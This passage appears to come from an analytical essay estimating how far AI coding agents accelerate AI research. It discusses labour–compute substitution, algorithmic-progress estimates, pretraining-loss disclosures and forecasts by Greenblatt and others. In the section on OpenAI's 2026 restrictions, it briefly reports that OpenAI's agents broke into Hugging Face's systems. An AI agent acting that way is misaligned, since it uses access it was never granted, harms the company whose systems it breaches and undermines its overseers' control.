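The data are too thin to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu say that every check gave qualitatively similar results, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the raw-compute estimate to 0.89, which is on the complements side of 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to rule out complements. A negative σ is impossible in their model, so they read −0.10 as zero. When they simulated the uncertainty in the data, the standard error on the −0.10 estimate rose to 0.42, so σ could be as high as about 0.7, the manufacturing value. Standard errors that group observations by lab are also likely to be too small,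 because there are only four labs.

Research compute is the weakest measurement. No lab publishes it, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one-third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. By contrast, Epoch AI's figures for the same year suggest that OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of its research compute. The assumed ratio could bias σ if the true ratio changed over time, but not if it is wrong by a constant factor.

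The assumption especially weakens the near-frontier estimate, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments per lab for the whole decade. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, and once the regression controls for it, only headcount is left to explain. The estimate of σ therefore depends on whether labs with training runs of a given size employed fewer people when staff were expensive relative to chips, which is weak evidence about how experiments and researchers combine. Having training compute on both sides also helps explain why the equation appears to fit so well, accounting for 98% of the variation.

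### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson doubts that estimates of σ from other industries apply to AI research. They mostly come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas full automation would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms take years to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful, but fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise a lab in weeks.

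He also points out that the estimates account for extra workers but not smarter ones. In a survey he cites of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee. This omission matters a great deal for predicting the effect of superhuman researchers, but less for coding agents, which mostly let the same people do more.

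His more direct reply is that labs need the information experiments produce, and they can get more of it from each chip. Researchers could choose better experiments, stop failing ones early, extrapolate from smaller runs and lose fewer runs to bugs. Suppose a quarter of a lab's experiment compute goes to runs that bugs ruin, and another quarter to runs that researchers would have stopped halfway through if they had looked more closely. Eliminating both kinds of waste would free 37.5% of the compute, enough for 1.6 times as many useful runs on the same chips.

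Today's agents can supply some of this. They can check code before a run starts, and OpenAI's agents monitor training runs more reliably than they do most other work. Agents also make small runs less work to set up. People still make most decisions about which experiments to run, and the interviewees disagreed about how much better choices would help. One thought competent researchers already choose nearly as well as possible. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so a team that found more of those would gain a lot.

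Reducing waste also has a limit, because a lab that has eliminated every bug can't save any more compute that way. And if good ideas get harder to find, each new one will take more experiments. Davidson answers that there are many routes to better AI and a lab needs only one that isn't short of compute, such as better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. One of the Forethought interviewees made a similar point about fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), which uses little compute and is limited more by talent. Davidson's argument holds for those improvements, but testing a new pretraining method still requires compute for pretraining runs.

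Agents also use chips, some of which could run experiments instead. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. At that rate, a year of 250 working days comes to $600,000. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower.

### Raw compute or near-frontier experiments

The growth of AI research since 2012 is an argument against a low σ. Between that year, when the image-recognition network AlexNet started the deep-learning boom, and 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew by roughly eight orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on frontier AI grew by perhaps three or four. If compute and researchers were strong complements, adding more of one of them should by now contribute almost nothing.

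If σ = 0.71, labour and compute mattered equally in 2012, and compute has since grown by a factor of 10^8 and labour by 10^3.5, the CES function gives compute a weight of under 2% today. Adding 1% more compute would then raise research output by less than 0.02%, yet labs spend more on research compute than on researchers. Assuming instead that the two matter equally today creates a similar problem for 2012, when extra researchers would have been almost useless.

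Counting near-frontier experiments rather than total compute weakens this argument considerably. The largest training runs grew along with total compute, so the number of trials a lab could run at, say, 1% of the largest run's size may hardly have changed. Suppose that number stayed constant while the effective supply of researchers grew tenfold. With σ still at 0.71 and equal weights at the start, labour's weight would have fallen from 50% to about 28%. Compute would be the tighter limit, but more researchers would still help, which seems a fair description of a lab today.

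Davidson gives two reasons to doubt that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck. First, labs might not need them if they can extrapolate from runs that use an ever smaller fraction of their compute. Second, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it has.

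But the worldwide count could have fallen while the count inside each leading lab held steady. Suppose a lab used to spend $1 million on a model and now spends $100 million. If it spends half as much again on trials that each cost a thousandth as much as the model, it can run 500 trials at either budget. Spending on AI rose so fast that leading labs may never have had to manage with fewer trials. The limit on near-frontier trials may even have loosened recently. Anthropic's spending on research compute grew about fivefold in the year to mid-2026, so unless its final runs grew as much, it could afford more large trials. If so, some of any acceleration since then would be due to chips rather than agents.

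Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if labs had a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers worked a tenth as fast. It would then be odd for a tenfold speedup to achieve almost nothing, since that would mean today's researchers happen to work at exactly the speed where the gains stop. But a lab that knows it needs both staff and chips will buy them in proportion, so that neither sits idle, and will end up near that point by design. Agents would then upset the balance by multiplying labour much faster than the lab can buy chips.

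Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0 (σ between 0.83 and 1), mainly because lower values imply a maximum speed-up that he finds implausibly low, such as less than 10-fold. That judgement rests partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, so it depends on the same kind of guess as the interviews. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum. Despite the bottleneck, he gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will at some point grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

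In September 2026, Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, still called the evidence on compute mixed. In their view, resolving the dispute depends on whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but nobody has shown to what extent they can do this for new ideas.

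### Trials that could settle it

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to measure how much compute limits researchers' progress. A lab could randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much they improve the algorithms. It could also test whether methods that worked in small training runs still work at a range of larger sizes. If most did, labs could rely on small runs, and compute would be less of a bottleneck. Other experiments would separate gains due to better data from gains due to better methods.

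Randomising access to agents as well as compute would give a clearer estimate of σ. The table gives the gain from a fourfold researcher uplift at three compute budgets, using the CES function with equal weights.

| σ | Budget of 1 | Budget of 4 | Budget of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Agents should help most on the teams with the most chips if compute holds researchers back, but on the teams with the fewest if researchers can replace compute with thought. Algorithmic improvement would be difficult to measure over a few months because one lucky idea could decide the result.

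Ho and Whitfill say the experiments may be impractical, because testing whether a method works at the frontier takes a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. Without experimental results, their own calculation relies on cost shares, as does the estimate from Anthropic's accounts. They put compute at 59% to 75% of research spending and so give labour a weight of about a third.

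### OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026

When OpenAI restricted its strongest models, it came close to running an unplanned experiment on how much chips matter. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the restrictions to a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. From 7 August, Astra could run only in research environments with higher security.

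According to OpenAI, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, and a 17.2% rise in the chips allocated to other models offset about 85% of that fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had held about a quarter of the allocation before the change, and that the total fell by about 2%. OpenAI says this is consistent with researchers moving some training and experiments to other models, and staff described finding new uses for compute they could no longer put toward Astra.

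Researchers evidently had other runs ready within days, which would be unlikely if the lab were short of ideas or code. This fits the backlog described in the interviews, which suggests that experiments were waiting for chips. OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

The figures do not measure the value of the replacement runs. OpenAI had already paid for the chips or committed to them, so almost any experiment was better than leaving them idle. If a displaced Astra run was worth 10 units of progress, the allocation would look the same whether the next run in the queue was worth 9 or 1. An extra chip would be very valuable in the first case but would add little in the second.

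The data also do not show that experiments on weaker models can replace experiments at the frontier. OpenAI says most of the Astra compute between 20 July and 6 August went to testing new safety and security measures, so much of what the other models absorbed was not capability research. The data cover only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. When OpenAI shut down and then restricted its training environment on 20 July, compute for reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. The limit in those weeks was usable software rather than compute, and coding agents can help with that.

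OpenAI's survey on what researchers would give up to keep coding agents compares compute and people more directly. In addition to the question that produced the 40% of headcount, it included a separate question about compute, and the median answer was 30% of the team's supply. If the two losses would reduce research output equally, a Cobb-Douglas function with labour weight a gives 0.6^a = 0.7^(1−a), so a is 0.41. This is within the range of 0.3 to 0.45 from Anthropic's accounts, and it doesn't depend on what labs pay for chips.

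The same answers imply that losing the agents would cut research output by about 19%, so having them multiplies output by about 1.23. That is well below the 1.5 to 1.7 that the CES function gives for an uplift of 2.83. The answers may understate the agents' value, since some respondents may have imagined using older agents instead of none.

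## How much of AI progress comes from better algorithms

The overall speed-up depends on the share of progress that comes from better algorithms. If a lab's algorithms improve twice as fast as normal, its models improve 1.5 times as fast when algorithms account for half of normal progress, and 1.8 times as fast when they account for four-fifths. Researchers can't observe this share directly, so they have to estimate it by comparing how quickly training becomes more efficient with how quickly training runs grow, and labs publish little about either.

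### Measuring efficiency gains

Estimating algorithmic progress requires the release date, training compute and capability of many models. The simplest method picks a score on some test and tracks the smallest amount of training compute that has reached it. If the first model to reach the score used 10^25 operations and another reached it two years later with 10^24, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. But few models land close to any one score, so a single outlier can skew the trend line. Epoch AI mentions trend lines of this kind that imply gains of 30,000-fold a year.

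Other studies fit one formula to all the models at once. Ho and other researchers used this method in a 2024 paper and estimated algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. Forecasters have often relied on that figure, but its data end in 2023, before labs began training models to reason at length before answering.

The newer estimate of sixfold a year, from Ho and colleagues, uses the formula

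capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the capability gained when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and b stands for the quality of the training recipe, including the data. An ordinary regression struggles to separate the two terms, because newer models usually have both more compute and better recipes. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within families of models that share a recipe and differ mainly in size. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each.

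The average k was 0.168. Ho and colleagues then calculated b for the most capable models of their time, leaving out those trained to imitate larger models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year's rise through compute alone, a lab would need about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9).

The table shows how much the answer depends on which family k is taken from. The last column is the yearly gain at fixed compute divided by 0.55, which is the total yearly rise in the best models' capability on the paper's scale.

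| Family used for k | k | Yearly gain at fixed compute | Yearly fall in compute needed | Algorithms' share of the total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 55% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 47% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 73% |

The efficiency figures differ by a factor of five, while the shares range only from about a half to three-quarters. A small k makes each point of capability appear to require a lot of compute, which inflates the efficiency figure exponentially but affects the share much less. A forecaster who needs only the share can therefore tolerate a poor estimate of efficiency. Statistical noise is a bigger problem, because the confidence intervals for the yearly gain at fixed compute run from 0.05 to 0.49, which would put the share anywhere from about a tenth to nine-tenths.

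Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They repeated the calculation for the models with the best recipes of their time (the highest b) instead of the most capable models, and got an estimate of about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. A model can set a capability record with a mediocre recipe if its developer spends enough on compute, so the two groups can improve at different rates.

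Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, by Epoch AI's count. The best guess in the essay that collects them is tenfold a year, including gains from post-training (everything after pretraining), with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The essay's most concrete example compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which suggests a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

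### From growth rates to a share

If A is the yearly efficiency gain and C the yearly growth in training compute, the share of progress that comes from algorithms is

share = ln A / (ln A + ln C)

Training compute (C) used to be easier to estimate from outside the labs. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, each GPT release before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times as large as the one before. GPT-3 came out in June 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so growth between them was about fivefold a year. GPT-5 then used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, partly because chips were scarce. A run on the old trend would have needed 10^27 operations and tied up at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

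Training compute at Anthropic seems to have grown slowly too. Co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some of them far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. For a rough baseline, Transformer cites leaked data that put GPT-4's training at about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, which comes to 2 × 10^25 operations if the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. A 10^26-operation model in November 2026, 3.7 years after GPT-4, would have used about five times as much compute, which is growth of only 1.5-fold a year.

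This figure is shaky because it compares two companies and because McCandlish's "most" doesn't rule out a larger model. If training runs instead grew at the same rate as OpenAI's total spending on compute, C would be about 3.

| Yearly efficiency gain (A) | C = 1.5 | C = 3 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the 2024 estimate) | 73% | 50% | 41% |
| 6 (the 2025 estimate) | 82% | 62% | 53% |
| 10 (Epoch AI's best guess) | 85% | 68% | 59% |

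Redwood Research's estimate that two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms corresponds to a sixfold algorithmic gain each year, with training compute growing about 2.4-fold a year. Two-thirds was a sensible middle value, but the recent disclosures point to a higher one.

A high algorithmic share does not necessarily mean that algorithms are improving faster, though. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a drop in C from 5 to 1.5 raises the algorithmic share from 53% to 82%, but effective compute then grows only 9-fold a year instead of 30-fold. Capability scores in 2025 and 2026 did not show the slowdown that this example implies, so either efficiency improved faster than it used to or the formula no longer fits.

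### When some labs have better methods than others

The 2024 study assumed that all labs have equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI's essay calls this assumption clearly false and cites a critique by Whitfill, who argued that it could bias the result substantially in either direction. The true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the study's estimate.

A hypothetical case shows how the bias arises. Suppose that ten times as much compute raises a model's capability by four points. A strong lab trains with ten times as much compute as its rival, perhaps because investors like its results, and its better methods add another four points. A formula that assumes equal methods attributes the whole eight-point gap to compute. Both labs then gain four points in a year without using more compute, so their efficiency has risen tenfold. But because the formula equates a tenfold increase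 in compute with eight points, it gives an efficiency gain of only about 3.2-fold, the square root of ten.

The error reverses if a weak lab uses ten times as much compute to match the strong one. More compute then seems to make no difference to performance, and almost all progress looks algorithmic. This case is common among record-setting models because a lab with poor methods sets a record only when it uses a great deal of compute.

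The highest recent estimates may suffer from this problem. Aaron Scher estimated catch-up progress, his term for how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls after a model first reaches it. For 2023 to 2025, he got 16- to 60-fold a year, depending on how he averaged across capability levels. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-authored the sixfold estimate, objected that a few models drive the result, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Their developers had used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily reach the same scores with far less.

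Suppose an inefficient lab is the first to reach some score, using 3 × 10^26 operations, when the most efficient lab could have reached it with 5 × 10^25. A year later, the most efficient lab reaches it with 5 × 10^24. Catch-up progress is then 60-fold. The most efficient lab's own improvement accounts for a factor of 10, and the initial gap between the two labs accounts for the remaining factor of 6.

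The 60 is useful for estimating how soon a small company could afford what only a very large one could afford last year. The 10 is more relevant to whether coding agents help frontier labs find better methods. A lab that is behind can also copy published methods or train on a leader's outputs. Much of that work is engineering, so coding agents may well speed up the followers more than the leader.

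### A few ideas whose value grows with scale

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was released at the end of 2024, nearly six years after GPT-2. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, they would have become about a million times as efficient over that period. Epoch AI's essay calls the usual estimates "fishy" because the two models have broadly similar designs.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to find the gains by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared a modern transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, or 2.23-fold a year.

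Most of that total comes from the transformer and from Chinchilla rebalancing, which is named after a DeepMind model and means dividing compute better between network size and training data. Both become more valuable as training runs get larger. The other changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined contributed little, and their value did not grow with scale.

The two measured points imply that the transformer's advantage grows about 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. A lab that only made its runs five times as large each year would therefore record a twofold yearly efficiency gain over the old design, without any new ideas. If its runs grew threefold a year, the gain would be about 1.6-fold. If a sixfold yearly gain includes this 1.6-fold gain from scale, only the remaining factor of 3.8 comes from work that faster researchers could speed up. With C at 3, the share that responds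 to research then falls from 62% to 46%.

That correction is probably too large for a lab today. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most 10^18 operations, and their LSTM experiments were smaller still. Their figure for 10^23 operations therefore extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude. They also left out improvements in data and post-training. Frontier labs also don't measure this year's methods against LSTMs.

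Davidson illustrates the last point with a guess at how labs measure algorithmic progress. In his invented example, a lab trains one model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and another in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It estimates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so it records a gain of about threefold. To remove the effect of scale, the lab should train a smaller version of the 2026 model with 10^25 operations and estimate how many the 2025 methods would need to match it. If the answer is 2.5 × 10^25, the gain is 2.5-fold. The bias is modest because little scaling happens in one year. Davidson wants companies to publish both numbers, which would show how much scale matters.

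Slow growth in training compute makes the bias even smaller. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year, the gain over an LSTM from scale alone would be only about 1.2-fold. So unless the disclosures about compute are misleading, little of the progress since 2024 can have come from old ideas becoming more valuable at scale. Epoch AI makes a similar argument that the source is better data.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sorts the gains by type and finds that little besides the transformer improved how models learn. He attributes the rest to better data, optimisation that will eventually reach a limit, and changes that an efficiency figure doesn't capture well, such as letting models handle longer inputs.

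Under the definitions used here, some of that optimisation adds to compute and leaves algorithmic progress unchanged. Code that keeps chips busy for more of each hour lets a lab do more operations for the same money, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations a model needs. Agents may be very useful for such work, and if so, their contribution will show up as larger training runs or more experiments.

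If Gundlach and colleagues are right about where the gains come from, more engineering labour would have added little to most of them. For example, rewriting an LSTM's code ten times as fast doesn't produce a transformer. Faster coding could help a lab try more unusual designs, but an idea whose value grows with scale may look useless, or even harmful, in a small trial, so the lab needs large trials, which require chips, to recognise it. In OpenAI's essay on model training, Pachocki is more hopeful about ideas, noting that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. He thinks an "avalanche" of pretraining advances could come, possibly as soon as 2027, from models that think of the advances themselves, which is a different ability from writing code quickly.

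Byrnes's account leaves more for engineers to do, since data and optimisation both reward steady effort, though the second has a limit.

### OpenAI's jump in pretraining

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its models, from GPT-3.5 onward, predict text after pretraining. It measures this by log-perplexity on part of its own codebase. Log-perplexity is a form of pretraining loss, and lower is better. A value of 0.90 means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, about as hard for the model as choosing between 2.5 equally likely options.

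*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to log-perplexity over time. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Coding agents spread through the labs at about the same time, so they are a possible cause.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) uses public information to propose a more detailed explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After fixing its pretraining problems, the company could apply those two years of human work and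 then use the chips it had accumulated. gw presents this as the explanation that alternatives must improve on, not as established fact.

On that account, the steep line reflects both better methods and a burst of compute, and neither came at regular yearly intervals. Averaged over a longer period that includes the plateau, log-perplexity fell by roughly 0.04 a year, from about 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. This is a quarter of the recent pace and nearly twice the earlier one. Even that comparison may be slightly off, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

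On this account, labour would matter, but with a long delay. Work from 2024 showed up in a model in 2026, so the full effect of code that agents wrote in 2026 may not appear for some time. A lab that compared this year's agent use with this year's progress would then be comparing the wrong years. The research also needed enough compute before it improved models, and more engineers could not have supplied that.

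### Equal loss, unequal capability

The same record shows almost no improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. But most estimates of algorithmic progress measure post-training poorly, because labs publish little about how much compute it uses.

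Kaplan responded to OpenAI by publishing the losses of Anthropic's own models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, gives these figures along with AECI scores for both companies' models. Each company measures loss on its own text, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
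| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than GPT-4o and scores ten points higher on the ECI. OpenAI's o3 predicts text about as well as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to reason step by step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores 10.5 points higher while predicting text equally well. That is a slightly faster rate than the 14 points a year by which the best ECI score has been rising, so better post-training alone kept Anthropic on trend.

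These gains may not be purely algorithmic, since reinforcement learning and longer reasoning when answering both use compute. But if the figure of 10^26 operations in Anthropic's disclosure about training compute covers all stages of training, it limits how much of the gain extra training could explain.

Kaplan's scores allow a rough check on algorithms' share of progress. On the scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150, the k of Ho and colleagues equals about nine points for every tenfold increase in compute. Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, 2.4 years after Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), and scores 49 points higher. If its training took ten times as much compute, which is plausible for a company that mostly stays under 10^26 operations, then compute accounts for nine of those points and algorithms account for the other 40, or about four-fifths.

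Over those 2.4 years, 40 points correspond to an efficiency gain of more than 60-fold a year, or roughly 30-fold with the k from LLaMA 2. Neither figure is very reliable, because the values of k come from the LLaMA models of 2023 and 2024, and compute may add more capability when training relies heavily on reinforcement learning. A point near 180 on the index may also be easier to gain than a point near 130. Algorithms' share of the gain is less sensitive to these uncertainties. If k were 50% higher, compute would have supplied about 14 of the 49 points, and algorithms would still account for over 70%.

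This agrees with Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capability. Anthropic has a stake in this, since it has been urging regulators to lower their threshold for training compute from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. However, McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers. He also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals. If so, the algorithmic share may be lower elsewhere. For the overall speed-up, an algorithmic share of 0.6 to 0.8 seems reasonable, with the upper end more likely for Anthropic.

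Engineers would have the most to do if AI progress came mainly from post-training. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and people or agents have to build and maintain each of them. They can test a new environment without a new pretraining run. If agents became good at this work, algorithmic progress could speed up within months. At OpenAI, however, this work is so far among the tasks that agents do worst.

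McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. Kaplan thinks a developer that put no limit on its internal research could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

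## Combining the steps into one estimate

If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code gives a researcher uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83, by Kwa's simple formula. With a labour weight of 0.55 and no extra chips for experiments, the research speed-up is 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. If better algorithms supply half of AI progress and training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, then

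overall speed-up = 0.5 × 1.77 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.39

The last step is easier to follow in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose the best score normally rises by 14 points a year, 7 from better algorithms and 7 from larger training runs. Faster research would raise the gain from algorithms to 12.4 points, while larger runs would still add 7. The total would be 19.4 points, or 1.39 times the usual 14, so models would improve as much in under nine months as they normally do in a year.

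Under the same formulas, doubling the pace of AI progress would require a research speed-up of 3, which takes a researcher uplift of 7.4 and about 54 times the original amount of code. If algorithms supply two-thirds of progress instead of half, an uplift of 5.3 and 28 times the code would be enough. Both estimates assume that agents help only with coding.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published a similar calculation in April 2026, after Anthropic reported that its staff estimated Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Greenblatt asked what would follow if that gain were a fourfold "serial labor acceleration", his term for researcher uplift, which counts all of the staff's work, not just coding.

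Greenblatt starts from a case with an easy answer. If everyone at a lab worked X times as fast and the lab also had X times as much experiment compute, research would go X times as fast. (This ignores the difference between having more chips and having faster ones.) The exponents on labour and compute must therefore add up to one. How to divide them is a judgement, and Greenblatt settles on

research speed-up = labour acceleration^0.55 × growth in experiment compute^0.45

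He thinks this form works reasonably well for increases of less than about 30-fold. Fourfold labour would then make algorithmic progress 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. With two-thirds of AI progress coming from algorithms, AI progress as a whole would go about 1.75 times as fast. That overall figure would be 1.3 with a labour exponent of 0.3 and 2.1 with an exponent of 0.7, the ends of his plausible range.

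But Greenblatt did not believe the fourfold figure. His own guess, which he describes as low in confidence and precision, was a speed-up of about 1.55 times for all work and 1.75 times for research engineering alone. Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the poll, and he expected that well-informed employees who had thought carefully about the question would answer closer to 1.5 than to 4. Just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) put the engineering speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times by April, and attributed the rise to better models, better tools and staff learning to use them. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, was also sceptical of the fourfold figure, because developers in METR's 2025 trial had overestimated their gains and because he thought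 the poll favoured heavy users of AI.

A researcher uplift of 1.55 gives a research speed-up of 1.27 and an overall speed-up of 1.18. Kwa uses the same exponents, so nearly all of the difference between the two results comes from researcher uplift. An uplift of 1.55 is consistent with eight times as much code only if about 70% of that code is padding or waste, or if coding took only about a fifth of the week before agents. Agents also improved between Greenblatt's estimate in April and Kwa's in July. By August Greenblatt had privately raised his estimate for research labour to 1.7, according to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

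Greenblatt also disputes Anthropic's estimate of the uplift needed to double the pace of progress, a threshold in the company's risk assessments. Anthropic wrote that a doubling would need roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which Greenblatt takes to mean about 40-fold. His own constants give 5.3-fold, and he understands that the AI Futures Project's model would require about eightfold. Most of this disagreement comes from the weight given to labour. If algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, the uplift needed to double its pace is about 10-fold at a weight of 0.4, 21-fold at 0.3 and 40-fold at 0.25. Anthropic's accounts suggest a weight of 0.3 to 0.45, so Greenblatt's reading of its claim implies a weight slightly below that range.

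### Which assumptions matter most

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others at the values that gave 1.39.

| Assumption | Starting value | Values tried | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the week spent coding before agents | 50% | 30% to 70% | 1.20 to 1.61 |
| Weight of labour in research | 0.55 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.18 to 1.54 |
| Algorithms' share of AI progress | 50% | 40% to 80% | 1.31 to 1.62 |
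| Real rise in useful code | 8-fold | 2.5-fold to 10-fold | 1.14 to 1.44 |
| Elasticity of substitution between labour and compute | 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 1.28 to 1.45 |
| Speed-up in work other than coding | none | none to 1.3 | 1.39 to 1.45 |

The estimate depends most on how researchers used to spend their time, which is also one of the easiest things for a lab to find out. The much-debated elasticity of substitution matters less at today's uplift. The lowest value in the table assumes that useful code rose only 2.5-fold, as METR's Nate Rush has suggested it might have. That assumption alone reduces the estimated gain by nearly two-thirds.

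Setting the first four assumptions all to their lowest values gives 1.03, and setting them all to their highest gives 2.7. Both combinations are unlikely, but the gap between the results shows that the formula can't establish much without good data.

Two of the starting values also have better-supported alternatives. Labs' spending suggests a labour weight nearer 0.4 than 0.55, and recent disclosures about training compute suggest that algorithms supply about 70% of progress rather than half. These two corrections nearly cancel out. Together they give an overall speed-up of 1.36 with an uplift of 2.83, or about 1.3 with a more cautious uplift of 2.3.

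None of these figures includes growth in experiment compute, since agents don't cause it. Kwa points out that this growth can speed up research more than agents do. With Greenblatt's exponents, tripling experiment compute multiplies research speed by 1.64. If a lab's compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast, but agents alone would only have doubled its speed.

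### What forecasters expected

An overall speed-up of 1.3 or 1.4 is far below the acceleration that forecasters have worried about. In a pilot survey described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters" with strong records in general forecasting, how likely a threefold acceleration was. This meant that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

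The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought improvements in post-training were the most likely source of a rapid acceleration and considered a large acceleration in physical compute unlikely. With Greenblatt's exponents, and half to two-thirds of progress coming from algorithms, agents could produce a threefold overall speed-up on their own only if researcher uplift reached a factor of 12 to 19. The last two-year period that could count for the question starts in January 2027, so uplift would have to rise that far very soon.

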